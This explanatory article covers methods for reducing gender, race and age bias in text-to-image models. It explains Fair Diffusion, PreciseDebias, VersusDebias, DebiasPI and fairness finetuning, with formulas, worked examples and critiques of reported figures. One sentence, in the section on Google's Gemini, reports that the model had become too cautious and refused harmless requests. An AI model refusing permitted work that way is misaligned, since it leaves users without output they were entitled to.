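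The push comes from Semantic Guidance, an image-editing technique from largely the same group, which Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SEGA*. They illustrate it with "a portrait of a king". Subtracting the direction for "male" from the noise prediction and adding the direction for "female" turns the king into a queen, and the picture stays a royal portrait. Formally, the technique adds a term $\gamma_t$ to ordinary guidance:

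$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]+\gamma_t$$

To compute the new term, the U-Net makes one more noise prediction for each description, using the description's text vectors $c_i$ in place of the prompt's. The difference from the prediction without a prompt gives the direction of the concept:

$$\psi_i=\pm\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

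The sign is plus for the description to promote and minus for the one to suppress. Most entries of $\psi_i$ are small and have little to do with the concept, so the program keeps only the largest and multiplies them by a scale $s_i$:

$$\mu_i=\begin{cases}s_i & \text{where } |\psi_i|\ge \operatorname{pct}_\lambda(|\psi_i|)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Here $\operatorname{pct}_\lambda$ is the value below which a fraction $\lambda$ of the entries fall. With the threshold $\lambda$ at 0.95, the method keeps only the top 5 per cent of entries, about 820 of the 16,384 numbers in the latent grid. It selects them again at every step, and they tend to lie in the part of the picture that needs to change. When Brack and colleagues added glasses to a face, the selected entries clustered where the glasses appeared.

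The complete steering term adds up the descriptions, each with a weight $g_i$, and includes a momentum term $\nu_t$:

$$\gamma_t=\sum_i g_i\,\mu_i\,\psi_i+s_m\,\nu_t$$

After each step, the program updates the momentum to $\rho\,\nu_t+(1-\rho)\,\gamma_t$, a running average of earlier pushes that starts at zero. Momentum strengthens the push where successive steps push in the same direction. During the first $\delta$ steps, called the warm-up, the program computes $\gamma_t$ and accumulates momentum but does not change the picture. Early steps determine most of the composition and later ones refine it, so a longer warm-up preserves more of the original picture but weakens the edit.

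The sample code for "firefighter" that Friedrich, Brack and colleagues published in *Repository to the Paper Fair Diffusion* gives typical values:

| Setting | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance scale | $s$ | 7 |
| Scale for each description | $s_i$ | 4 |
| Threshold | $\lambda$ | 0.95 |
| Warm-up | $\delta$ | 10 steps |
| Momentum scale | $s_m$ | 0.3 |
| Momentum memory | $\rho$ | 0.6 |
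| Weight of each description | $g_i$ | 1 |

If the summed push from the descriptions stayed the same at a given position at every step, momentum at these settings would eventually multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. Nearly all of that increase would build up by the end of the ten warm-up steps. The settings are otherwise gentle, since Brack and colleagues report that a scale of 3 or 4 is enough for delicate changes and that the scale can often go above 20 without damaging the picture.

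Two descriptions raise the number of U-Net runs per step from two to four, so steering roughly doubles the computation for each picture.

A simpler approach would be to add the word "female" to the prompt whenever the draw calls for a woman. In their preprint, Friedrich and colleagues object that a program would have to understand each sentence well enough to place the word, whereas a separate description works with any sentence. In their comparison on a few firefighter pictures, Semantic Guidance changed the person and kept the scene, while adding "female" to the prompt changed helmets, clothes and backgrounds and sometimes still failed to produce a woman. A longer prompt, which stated that anyone can be a firefighter irrespective of gender, gave entirely different pictures and didn't reliably change the person's sex either.

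A few example pictures can't show how often that happens, but Brack and colleagues provide some broader evidence. They asked people to compare edits by Semantic Guidance with edits by Composable Diffusion, an earlier technique that also combines several noise predictions. When both methods had made the requested change, people judged the Semantic Guidance picture more faithful to the original in 83 per cent of cases and the Composable Diffusion picture in 13 per cent.

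### What a random draw can deliver

The draw sets the target distribution, but the pictures match it only if the steering works nearly every time. Suppose the draw is 50/50, steering towards women succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, and steering towards men always succeeds. Women then make up 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent, of the pictures, which is just outside the fair band of 46 to 54 per cent.

Such lopsided success is likely for an occupation that the base model draws almost entirely as men, because steering towards men has nothing to change there. More generally, let $b$ be the share of women without steering, and suppose that steering turns a fraction $r$ of the pictures that need to change, in either direction. The distance from equal shares that remains is

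$$\tfrac12-\hat b=(1-r)\left(\tfrac12-b\right)$$

where $\hat b$ is the share of women after steering. With $r=0.9$, an occupation with no women ends up at 45 per cent, one with 30 per cent women at 48, and one that was already balanced stays at 50. An all-male occupation needs a success rate of at least 92 per cent to reach the fair band. A balanced occupation stays balanced however poorly the steering works, so the most skewed occupations are the real test.

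Brack and colleagues measured how often single edits succeed by generating 250 faces with the prompt "an image of the face of a random person" and trying to change ten attributes, including gender. Three people judged each result. For gender, most of the judges agreed on 99 per cent of 241 pictures, and the edit succeeded in all of those. The same edit may fail more often with a prompt such as "firefighter", which has much stronger associations with one sex, because the prompt's own guidance then pulls strongly towards men.

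Someone who knew the success rate could adjust the draw to compensate. In the first example, drawing women 55.6 per cent of the time would bring their share to 50 per cent. But the success rate could differ between occupations, so each entry in the table might need its own correction.

### Results for sex and age

To measure the effect on gender, Friedrich and colleagues regenerated all 37,500 pictures with the same starting noise and settings, such as guidance scale and number of steps, and added only the steering. Any differences between the two sets therefore come from Fair Diffusion. They charted six occupations individually, including "firefighter", "designer" and "aide". The base model was outside the fair band for most of them, and Fair Diffusion brought all six inside it, whether the base model had overrepresented men or women.

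For the full list of occupations, Fair Diffusion reports separate medians for those that lean female in LAION and those that lean male. Without this split, strong biases in opposite directions would cancel, and the average over all occupations would put even the unmodified model inside the fair band. The unmodified model's median was well outside the band in both groups. With Fair Diffusion, both medians were inside it.

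That is a large reduction in gender bias, though a median describes only the middle occupation in each group. Occupations still vary considerably in the charts, and some of that variation must be chance. Even if steering never failed, a random 50/50 draw over 250 pictures would put nearly one occupation in five outside the band. A perfect method would get all six occupations inside it only about 30 per cent of the time, so the six individual charts are better read as illustrations. Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the fact that gender isn't binary and that appearance alone doesn't determine it. They also found that the method failed for "dishwasher", because "the face of a dishwasher" mostly produced the front of a kitchen appliance.

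All of these shares depend on the FairFace classifier, which the authors say they cannot guarantee to be free of bias. Brack and colleagues found that another face classifier was over 95 per cent accurate on photographs but below 20 per cent for some attributes on generated faces, so they used human judges instead. Sex is usually among the easier attributes to label, and a shift from almost no women to about half is too large for modest labelling errors to explain. It is much less certain whether an occupation's share of women is 45 or 47 per cent.

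The wording of the descriptions made a difference. Friedrich and colleagues tried four alternatives on the full list of occupations:

- promoting "female person" or "male person" without suppressing the other
- suppressing "male person, female person" together while promoting one of them
- suppressing "gender" while promoting "female gender" or "male gender"
- suppressing female, male and non-binary persons together while promoting "female person" or "male person"

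Each alternative reduced the bias compared with the base model, but none brought both medians into the fair band. Promoting a concept alone worked fairly well. Suppressing and promoting a concept at the same time made the two edits interfere with each other, and the model seemed to interpret the word "gender" poorly. The authors note that they used rather low settings, and that stronger ones would enforce the change more firmly but also alter more of the picture. Some of the alternatives might therefore have reached the band with stronger settings.

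The journal version repeats the gender test on three other image models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF (which generates pixels directly instead of a latent grid) and Paella (which works on a grid of discrete tokens). Gender bias was high in all three, and Fair Diffusion reduced it in each.

The preprint had only example pictures for age, but the journal version measures it. Friedrich and colleagues divided people into three groups, aged 0 to 19, 20 to 39, and 40 or over, and aimed for a third of each, within four percentage points. For each picture, the program randomly selected one group to promote and suppressed the other two. To get someone aged 40 or over, it promoted "old person" and suppressed "child, young person" and "middle-aged person". The base model drew mostly people between 20 and 39, but with Fair Diffusion all three groups were within the target range. The age groups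 are broad, so the result doesn't show whether people in the oldest group look 45 or 80.

For race, Fair Diffusion gives only example pictures as evidence, such as "A photo of a woman" steered in turn towards "Asian", "Indian", "African" and other descriptions. The faces changed visibly, including the hair, lips, nose and chin, but nobody counted how often the steering worked or whether a batch of pictures reached a racial target. The journal version's measurements cover 487,500 generated pictures, but none of those batches tested race, two attributes at once or an unequal target.

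Unequal targets matter because Friedrich and colleagues present the freedom to choose proportions as one of the method's main strengths. A user could ask for 70 per cent women, or match their country's workforce statistics, by changing the odds of the draw. This should work, but missed edits cause a larger shortfall as the target moves further from the base model's proportions. If steering succeeds 90 per cent of the time for an occupation that the base model always depicts as male, a target of 70 per cent women yields 63 per cent.

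### Unlisted prompts, several attributes and non-binary people

A lookup table can only correct biases that someone has entered. If it lists "firefighter" but not "a person putting out a house fire", the second prompt gets no steering. The experiments don't test this weakness, because Friedrich and colleagues steered every occupation on their list, whether or not the base model was biased. They say users can enter known biases beforehand, and they name automatic detection of unfairness as a future goal.

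Matching on single words can also cause the opposite error. A table that matches "firefighter" will also match "a male firefighter" unless it has a rule for such cases, and half the draws will then steer the image against the user's request. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors with a benchmark called DivBench and found that many methods for increasing diversity wrongly altered attributes specified in the prompt. A version of Fair Diffusion guided by a language model increased diversity without this error. The recognition step therefore seems fixable without changing the steering, although the fix adds a second model.

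To correct a known bias, Fair Diffusion needs a description that Stable Diffusion interprets correctly. For "a photo of a happy couple", the base model tended to show a man and a woman. Steering towards "homosexual" often gave two men, and Friedrich and colleagues needed the word "lesbian" to get two women, so using "homosexual" alone would have introduced a skew towards male couples.

Brack and colleagues argue that corrections to several attributes mostly don't interfere with each other, because each concept uses only a small part of the noise prediction. They tested two combinations of four edits, making all four to the same face at once. Glasses, a smile, curls and a beard all appeared together in 90.7 per cent of pictures. Removing a smile and adding make-up, a hat and a female appearance all succeeded in 75.6 per cent. In the second combination, the gender edit succeeded every time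 and the hat failed most often.

If the four edits in the second set were independent, all four would succeed together about 85 per cent of the time, given their individual success rates. The observed rate was lower, but the sample had only 45 faces, so the difference could be chance. Neither set included race. Steering for race and for sex would both mainly change the face and hair, so these edits are more likely to interfere with each other than edits that add a hat and a smile. Friedrich and colleagues concede that attributes may interfere, and that their definition of fairness requires every attribute to be known, measurable and separable from the others.

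The Fair Diffusion paper likewise acknowledges that gender isn't binary, and attributes its binary treatment to the lack of suitable classifiers and Stable Diffusion's limited ability to represent non-binary people. It reports that instructions mentioning non-binary people gave fragile results. But in the experiment it cites, "non-binary person" appeared only among the descriptions to suppress, and the program always steered the image towards a man or a woman. The experiment shows that adding the phrase to that list didn't help, but it didn't test steering towards a non-binary person. FairFace couldn't have detected success in such a test anyway, because it has only two gender labels.

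Fair Diffusion steers each image towards the group selected by the draw, using the model's own representation of that group. Brack and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion associates gender with stereotyped features, and that any editing method that relies on its representations will inherit them. For example, if the model gives women heavy make-up, the women that Fair Diffusion adds to pictures of firefighters may wear it too. Measurements of statistical parity would not detect this stereotype, because women would still appear in 50 per cent of the pictures.

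## PreciseDebias: rewriting the prompt with a language model

PreciseDebias adds a demographic attribute to the prompt without changing the image model. If a prompt begins "A nurse wearing a blue smock", a language model might change the opening to "A Black nurse". Over many requests, it adds "White", "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" at set rates, and Stable Diffusion draws each picture from the rewritten prompt. In *PreciseDebias*, Clemmer, Ding and Feng built the rewriter from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

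A language model without this training can also add an ethnicity when asked, but it may choose some groups more often than others. Clemmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which such instructions overrepresented certain groups, reversing the original bias. Their training therefore has to teach LLaMA both where to put the word and how often to choose each group.

### The training pairs

Clemmer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write the training prompts. They gave it five to ten handwritten examples and asked for descriptions of a person in a specific occupation, always including the person's ethnicity. They then listed the ethnic terms in the results and deleted them with regular expressions. Each stripped prompt became a training input, and a version with an ethnicity became the target output. In one pair, "a female nurse" in a neonatal unit becomes "a female Hispanic nurse".

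The full set has only 560 prompts, and the training used LoRA on four graphics cards. Every pair adds an ethnicity, so the data contain no prompts that the model should leave unchanged, such as "a Black nurse" or a landscape without people.

### Measuring the shortfall and training against it

PreciseDebias alternates between measuring the rewriter's choices and training it. To measure them, the program has LLaMA rewrite each prompt in a set $I$ several times and counts how many of the rewritten prompts name each group. The shortfall for group $c$ is

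$$\Delta_c=G_c-\frac{A_c}{|E|}$$

where $G_c$ is the target share, $A_c$ the number of rewritten prompts that name the group, and $|E|$ the number of all rewritten prompts. The program ignores groups that already exceed their target, because training can only push LLaMA towards a word. When one group's share rises, the others must fall anyway.

For each group that falls short, the program finetunes LLaMA on pairs that add that group, with a learning rate of

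$$R_c=\frac{r\,\Delta_c}{|I|}$$

The learning rate determines how far each training example moves the weights, so examples for a group with a larger shortfall move them further. The constant $r$ is the same for all groups. After training, the program measures the shortfalls again and repeats the cycle until every one is below a threshold $t$.

For example, suppose that in one round the program rewrites each of 100 prompts ten times and counts the 1,000 results. The targets are the US workforce shares for 2022 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed industry, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

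| Group | Target | Rewritten prompts | Shortfall | Learning rate if $r=0.0007$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.0% | 500 (50%) | 27.0 points | 0.00000189 |
| Black | 12.6% | 300 (30%) | none | no training |
| Asian | 6.7% | 100 (10%) | none | no training |
| Hispanic | 18.5% | 100 (10%) | 8.5 points | 0.00000060 |

The program would finetune LLaMA on the "White" pairs and then on the "Hispanic" pairs, with a learning rate about three times as high for the "White" pairs. If the next count gave 64 per cent White, 14 Black, 7 Asian and 15 Hispanic, the White share would still be 13 points short and the Hispanic share 3.5 points short, so the next round would use correspondingly smaller learning rates.

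These targets add up to 114.8 per cent, because the Bureau counts Hispanic people of any race and counts many of them again as white, Black or Asian. If each rewritten prompt names exactly one group, the actual shares add up to 100, and at least one group must stay 3.7 points or more below its target. With a threshold below that, the loop would never end unless LLaMA sometimes named two groups in one prompt, as in "a Black Hispanic nurse". In their experiments, Clemmer and colleagues chose ten iterations, which worked best for most groups.

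The measurement also pools all prompts, so a rewriter that made every nurse Black and every executive white could meet the overall target while creating a new stereotype. The training discourages this because each group's pairs cover the whole range of prompts, but the stopping rule would not detect it.

LLaMA's weights store the chosen rates, so a new target requires more training, whereas a user of Fair Diffusion only has to edit a number. A simpler design would pick the group with a random-number generator and use the language model only to insert the word for that group into the prompt. This would match any target, apart from random variation, without the proportional training. Clemmer and colleagues didn't compare their method with this alternative.

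### What the success rates measure

Clemmer and colleagues tested the complete system by generating 45 pictures for each generic prompt, in nine runs of five. They labelled ethnicity and gender by hand and left out pictures without people. Their charts show the ethnicity and gender shares moving closer to the targets over about ten iterations. Of the four values of $r$ they tried, 0.0007 gave the most consistent improvement.

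The paper's main numerical results are success rates, the percentage of pictures that show the attribute LLaMA added to the prompt. The overall rate was 97.6 per cent for ethnicity. For gender, the paper reports 99.9 per cent, but its counts (2,860 of 2,866 pictures) work out to 99.8 per cent.

| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 2,974 | 595 | 280 | 638 | 4,487 |
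| Successes | 2,920 | 590 | 280 | 590 | 4,380 |
| Success rate | 98.2% | 99.2% | 100% | 92.5% | 97.6% |
| Share of all pictures | 66.3% | 13.3% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 100% |

The paper reports 91.9 per cent for Hispanic people, but its counts give the 92.5 per cent shown here. The lower figure comes from a failure rate calculated by dividing the 48 failures by the number of successes instead of the total number of pictures.

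This kind of success rate resembles BiasIG's explicit bias score. It shows that Stable Diffusion usually draws what the added word specifies, but not that LLaMA adds each word at the right rate. A rewriter that added "White" to every prompt would score 98.2 per cent. Two thirds of the ethnicity pictures came from prompts that specified a white person, which the base model often draws even when the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity. But this barely inflates the overall rate, because the unweighted average of the four groups' rates is 97.5 per cent.

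At rates this high, missed edits hardly affect the balance of the sexes. If men and women are chosen with equal probability and 99.8 per cent of edits succeed, an occupation that the base model depicts entirely as men ends up with 49.9 per cent women. The result for Hispanic people is less certain because the labellers could judge only by appearance. BiasIG leaves out Latino people for that reason.

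If the counts in the table come from the finished rewriter, they also show how closely it matched its target. Scaled down to total 100, the workforce shares are 67.1 per cent white, 11.0 Black, 5.8 Asian and 16.1 Hispanic. Each group's share of the pictures is within about two points of these figures. The white share is almost 11 points below the original target of 77 per cent.

Clemmer and colleagues reject equal shares as impractical because there are so many ethnicities, and prefer a target that the developer chooses for a particular use. The workforce target requires a fairly small change in the share of white people. BiasIG's labeller classified 79 per cent of the people in the base model's pictures of "an attractive person" as white, which is already close to the target of 77 per cent. The mix in the table would still have a pairwise frequency gap of 0.30, out of a maximum of 0.50,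 if the target were equal shares.

Clemmer and colleagues compared PreciseDebias with two simpler ways of editing a prompt. The first uses regular expressions and fails on "A construction worker stands next to a white truck". It matches the truck's colour as a racial term and leaves the prompt unchanged, and all the sample pictures show white workers. PreciseDebias varied the workers and kept the truck white. The second uses named entity recognition, software that finds people, places and organisations in a text. It turned "Jim from accounting" into "Hispanic Jim from accounting".

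These examples show why rewriting prompts requires some understanding of language, but each is a single prompt, and the paper doesn't count how often the errors occur. Nor does it compare PreciseDebias with Fair Diffusion or any other debiasing method. Luo and colleagues later made such a comparison using BiasIG, where PreciseDebias raised the base model's implicit score from 86.6 to 93.4.

### Any image model, including closed ones

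PreciseDebias changes only the text prompt, so Clemmer and colleagues say it could also work with other image models, such as the commercial systems DALL-E and Midjourney. They tested it only with Stable Diffusion. Each picture needs one run of the language model and no extra runs of the U-Net.

OpenAI already rewrites prompts in its own products. In July 2022, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement does not explain how the technique works, but OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the method used in the next version. The language model GPT-4 expands the user's request into a detailed prompt, and OpenAI instructs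 it to describe more diverse people when the request leaves this open.

OpenAI scored several versions of this system on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The score was 60.8 with the original instructions and 64.0 with improved ones. Adding a second rewriting step raised it to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the language model. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because a second step would have made the system slower and more complex.

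*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) found that DALL-E 3's prompt expansion did not add diversity to some prompts that needed it. The expanded prompt for "a group of rich people" called for a diverse group, but the one for "rich people" did not. For "a successful person", none of the 20 expanded prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

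### One target for every prompt

The opposite failure is to diversify a prompt whose context already settles who should appear. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after users obtained images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, so the episode shows the danger of diversifying images without regard to context, whatever the technique.

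PreciseDebias has the same risk because it uses one target for all prompts. If LLaMA followed its trained rates, it would describe a shopkeeper in Tokyo as white about two times in three. LLaMA may have learned enough about Tokyo in its original training to deviate from those rates, but none of the three algorithms rewards it for doing so.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much historical accuracy image models lose when asked for diversity. They collected 756 groups of participants in historical events, established from Wikipedia which races or genders took part, and generated pictures with and without a request for diversity. For race, they checked whether each picture correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups. Adding "from diverse racial groups" to the prompt lowered the accuracy of Stable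 Diffusion 2.0 from 63.7 to 58.6 per cent, and that of DALL-E 3 from 64.9 to 56.6 per cent. Even without the request, both models were wrong in more than a third of these checks.

The loss is avoidable. When a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia and added what it found to the prompt, DALL-E 3's accuracy rose to 68.6 per cent, higher than without any request for diversity. Friedrich and colleagues used DivBench to test a rewriter that decides for each prompt which attributes may vary. The language model Llama 3 repeatedly completes a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt, such as a pope or a farmer, and the majority answer determines which attributes the program may add. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this rewriter did better than both versions of Fair Diffusion at adding diversity where it was missing and at leaving it out where it did not belong. The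 benchmark has only 60 terms, but the result suggests that the context objection applies more to a fixed target than to prompt rewriting itself.

More recent rewriters include a similar check. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) treats any attribute that the user names as fixed, so "a female nurse" stays female while her race and age may vary. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied newer image models with a built-in language model and found that the developers' standing instructions to the language model can add gendered associations to a neutral prompt. Their method, FairPro, has the language model write a new instruction for each prompt that guards against likely stereotypes and preserves whatever the user specified. It reduced bias in the models they tested and made generation 5 to 23 per cent slower.

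### VersusDebias: additions fitted to each image model

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *VersusDebias*, make a narrower objection to using a single target. Far more nurses are women than men, so drawing equal numbers of each can move the pictures further from the real workforce. This is an error only if the pictures are meant to match the workforce, since they would meet an equal-shares target. They also object that earlier rewriting methods rely on the image model to follow the added word, which models do to different degrees.

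VersusDebias therefore prepares a separate list of additions for each occupation and each image model. It generates pictures for 103 occupations, with 20 prompts for each, and uses the finetuned InternVL labeller to classify sex, race and age. It compares each group's share of the pictures with the targets that BiasIG also uses, and adds every under-represented group to the occupation's list. It then generates new pictures with those additions, repeats the process, and keeps the list that brought the pictures closest to the target.

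Repeating a group on a list can compensate for an image model that often fails to depict that group when prompted. Suppose 20 per cent of the people in an occupation should be elderly, but the model draws elderly people only when the prompt includes the word "elderly", and then only half the time. A list of 20 entries would need "elderly" eight times instead of four. PreciseDebias can't make this correction, because its training loop counts words in prompts without checking the generated images.

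When a user enters a prompt, a small language model finds the person in it, checks whether the prompt already names a protected attribute, and matches the person to the closest occupation that has a prepared list. The program then picks a random entry from that list. The model's training data include prompts that already name an attribute and prompts without people, so it learns when to add nothing. Preparing lists of 20 entries took about nine hours on one graphics card.

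Luo and colleagues tested the method on 122 occupations outside the original 103. They report cosine similarity multiplied by 100, without BiasIG's rescaling, so a score of 72 would be 86 on BiasIG's scale.

| | Gender | Race | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 91.4 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 72.0 |
| PreciseDebias | 86.9 | 95.6 | 54.1 | 80.1 |
| VersusDebias | 95.1 | 87.6 | 73.2 | 85.9 |

For this test, PreciseDebias's racial target was changed to world population shares, which the scoring also uses. It then did better on race than VersusDebias, probably because VersusDebias adds only one attribute at a time, so many of its prompts name no race. PreciseDebias did worse on gender, where it still aimed for equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, although naming a race can also shift the gender balance. It barely changed the age score because it never mentions age. The scores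 therefore reflect how closely each method's targets match those used in scoring as much as they reflect the quality of the rewriting.

VersusDebias also raised the total scores of two newer models, SDXL from 76.7 to 89.8 and PixArt-Σ from 71.8 to 88.1. Another table in the same paper lists VersusDebias's age score on the base model as 77.2 instead of 73.2, and its total as 87.1, but the improvement is large either way.

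### DebiasPI: counting what has already appeared

*DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for people, such as newspaper editors, who use a commercial image generator and can't retrain it. The user sets a quota for each group, for example 25 women and 25 men. DALL-E 3 chooses a group for each picture, and the program subtracts one from that group's quota. Once a quota reaches zero, the prompt includes an instruction to stop choosing that group.

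When DALL-E 3 illustrated 200 invented headlines about career success without any intervention, all but three pictures showed men, and about 90 per cent of the figures were white. Offering a choice of "male" or "female" reduced the share of men to 71 per cent, and asking for equal numbers reduced it to 56 per cent. With the counting switched on, the numbers matched the quotas. In a batch of 50 pictures with nine racial groups, each group appeared five or six times.

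Counting also removes the chance variation of a random draw. If each of 50 pictures is randomly assigned a man or a woman with equal odds, the number of women typically differs from 25 by three or four, while a quota can produce exactly 25 of each. This helps only within a batch, since a user who asks for one picture gets whichever group DALL-E 3 is biased toward.

The exact match is partly built in, because the program can use DALL-E 3's own label for the group it drew. Bonna and colleagues confirmed one result with a separate classifier, which found 45 women and 5 men in 50 pictures when they had asked for 90 per cent women. Another result is harder to interpret, because they describe a target of 90 per cent white people as met, but their table shows 40 of 50, or 80 per cent.

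The method could not control skin tone. Even when the quotas strongly favoured light skin, DALL-E 3 never produced any of the four palest shades on the ten-shade scale. When the quotas specified race instead, the people in all nine groups had medium brown skin. Quotas and rewritten prompts can change how often the model draws a group, but the results still depend on what it draws when given the group's name.

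## Fairness finetuning: the loss and the gradient

Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias pick a group for each picture and then request it in words. In fairness finetuning, Shen and colleagues instead train the model in advance until random starting noise alone produces the target distribution of groups. The finetuned model should then show a woman about half the time for "a photo of the face of a firefighter, a person", with no change to the prompt or the denoising steps.

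The method also defines the groups differently, using a classifier trained on photographs of faces to determine who counts as a woman or as Black. The other two methods depend on what Stable Diffusion associates with those words. Shen and colleagues say it is uncertain whether relying on those associations would avoid stereotypes or marginalise fewer people, and they don't present classifiers as clearly fairer.

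Most finetuning of diffusion models repeats the original training on new pictures, with the same squared error between true and predicted noise as the loss. That loss scores one noise prediction at a time, but skew exists only across a batch of finished pictures. Fairness finetuning therefore computes its loss on finished pictures and backpropagates it through the sampling steps to the weights. *LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as finetuning on balanced data, which is misleading because the model trains on its own output. Real photographs are used only to train the classifiers and to keep the generated faces realistic.

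### From a batch of faces to training targets

To compute the distributional alignment loss, the program must determine which people in a batch should change and which should stay the same. It first generates $N$ pictures from one prompt with the current model. A face detector finds the largest face in each picture $i$, and the classifier $h$ returns a vector $\mathbf p^{(i)}$ with a probability for each of $K$ classes. For sex, a face might get 0.6 for male and 0.4 for female.

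The program then draws $N$ classes at random from the target distribution $\mathcal D$. Each draw $\mathbf u$ is a vector with a 1 for the class drawn and zeros elsewhere. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the least total distance, pairs the faces with the draws:

$$\sigma^*=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal S_N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathbf p^{(i)}-\mathbf u^{(\sigma_i)}\right|_2$$

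Here $\mathcal S_N$ contains every way of pairing $N$ faces with $N$ draws, and $\sigma_i$ is the draw that face $i$ receives. The best pairing changes the faces as little as possible, as measured by the classifier's probabilities.

One set of draws may contain too many women by chance, so the program averages over all possible draws:

$$\mathbf q^{(i)}=\mathbb E_{\mathbf u^{(1)},\dots,\mathbf u^{(N)}\sim\mathcal D}\left[\mathbf u^{(\sigma_i^*)}\right]$$

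The entries of $\mathbf q^{(i)}$ are the chances that face $i$ receives each class. With few classes a formula gives them exactly, and with more classes the program estimates them by averaging over many random draws. The most likely class becomes the face's target $y^{(i)}$, and its probability becomes the confidence $c^{(i)}$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\left[c^{(i)}\ge C\right]\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\left(h(x^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\right)$$

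The bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold $C$ and 0 otherwise, so faces with uncertain targets don't contribute to the loss. The cross-entropy $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Suppose that four faces have female probabilities of .4, .3, .2 and .1, and that the target is half women and half men. The classifier would classify all four as men. If the draws contain two women, the closest pairing assigns "female" to the first two faces, and if they contain one, only to the first. The first face is therefore assigned "female" unless all four draws are male, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening. The second needs at least two female draws, the third at least three and the last all four.

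| Female probability | Chance of "female" | Target | Confidence | Counts if $C=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | 15/16 | female | .94 | yes |
| .3 | 11/16 | female | .69 | no |
| .2 | 5/16 | male | .69 | no |
| .1 | 1/16 | male | .94 | yes |

Only the first and last faces remain. Their cross-entropies are $-\ln 0.4=0.92$ and $-\ln 0.9=0.11$, so the loss is $(0.92+0.11)/4$, or about 0.26. About 90% of it comes from the first face, which already looked most like a woman.

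Shen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 when they corrected gender or race alone. They lowered it to 0.6 for gender and race together, and used 0.7 when they added age. All four faces in the example would count at 0.6, but the middle two would fall just short of 0.7.

### What the threshold does in a full batch

With two classes, the matching amounts to sorting the faces by their female probability, so a face's target depends only on its rank. In the gender experiment, a batch had 24 pictures. If each contains a face, then with a threshold of 0.8 and a 50/50 target distribution, the ten highest-ranked faces get the target "female", the ten lowest-ranked get "male", and the middle four get no target.

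If a model drew only men, the loss would push ten faces in the batch towards being female. It would push none if the batch had anywhere from 10 to 14 women. This tolerance is useful because even a perfectly fair model would produce exactly 12 women in only 16 per cent of batches, but between 10 and 14 in about 69 per cent.

Shen and colleagues considered a simpler design that fixes the targets at half male and half female. They object that an exact split is too strict for a finite batch and ignores how sensitive the matching is to small changes in the classifier's output. In the four-face example, a fixed split would label the second face "female" and the third "male" with full certainty, although a small change in that output could swap them. Averaging over random draws shows that both targets are uncertain, and the threshold removes them.

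Even with the tolerance, training would, over many batches, keep pushing a model that averages ten women in 24 towards equality. About 42 per cent of its batches would have fewer than ten women, while only about 3 per cent would have more than 14.

Unequal targets can distort training when batches are small. If a quarter of the people in a batch of four should be old, the oldest-looking face has a 68 per cent chance of the target "old". A confidence threshold of 0.7 excludes that face from the loss but keeps the other three, which have the target "young" with confidences of 74 per cent or more. The loss would then train the model only towards young people, even though a quarter should be old. Shen and colleagues used 40 pictures per batch in their age experiment, the most in any of their main experiments.

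That experiment also used a different loss, which aligned age separately within the combinations of gender and race. Otherwise, the overall shares could be right even if all the young people were white women and all the old people were Black men.

### Keeping the rest of the picture

A model finetuned against a classifier can learn to fool it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a standard image classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on catlike textures.

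Fairness finetuning therefore adds two losses that limit how pictures can change. For every picture $x^{(i)}$, a frozen copy of the base model generates an original $o^{(i)}$ from the same prompt and the same starting noise. The image preservation loss compares the two:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{img}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left(1-\cos\left(\text{CLIP}(x^{(i)}),\text{CLIP}(o^{(i)})\right)\right)+\left(1-\cos\left(\text{DINO}(x^{(i)}),\text{DINO}(o^{(i)})\right)\right)\right]$$

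CLIP's image encoder learned from pictures with captions, while DINO, an image encoder from Meta, learned from pictures alone, so they capture somewhat different kinds of similarity. Each term is 0 when the two pictures' vectors point in the same direction. Shen and colleagues caution that both encoders may have their own biases.

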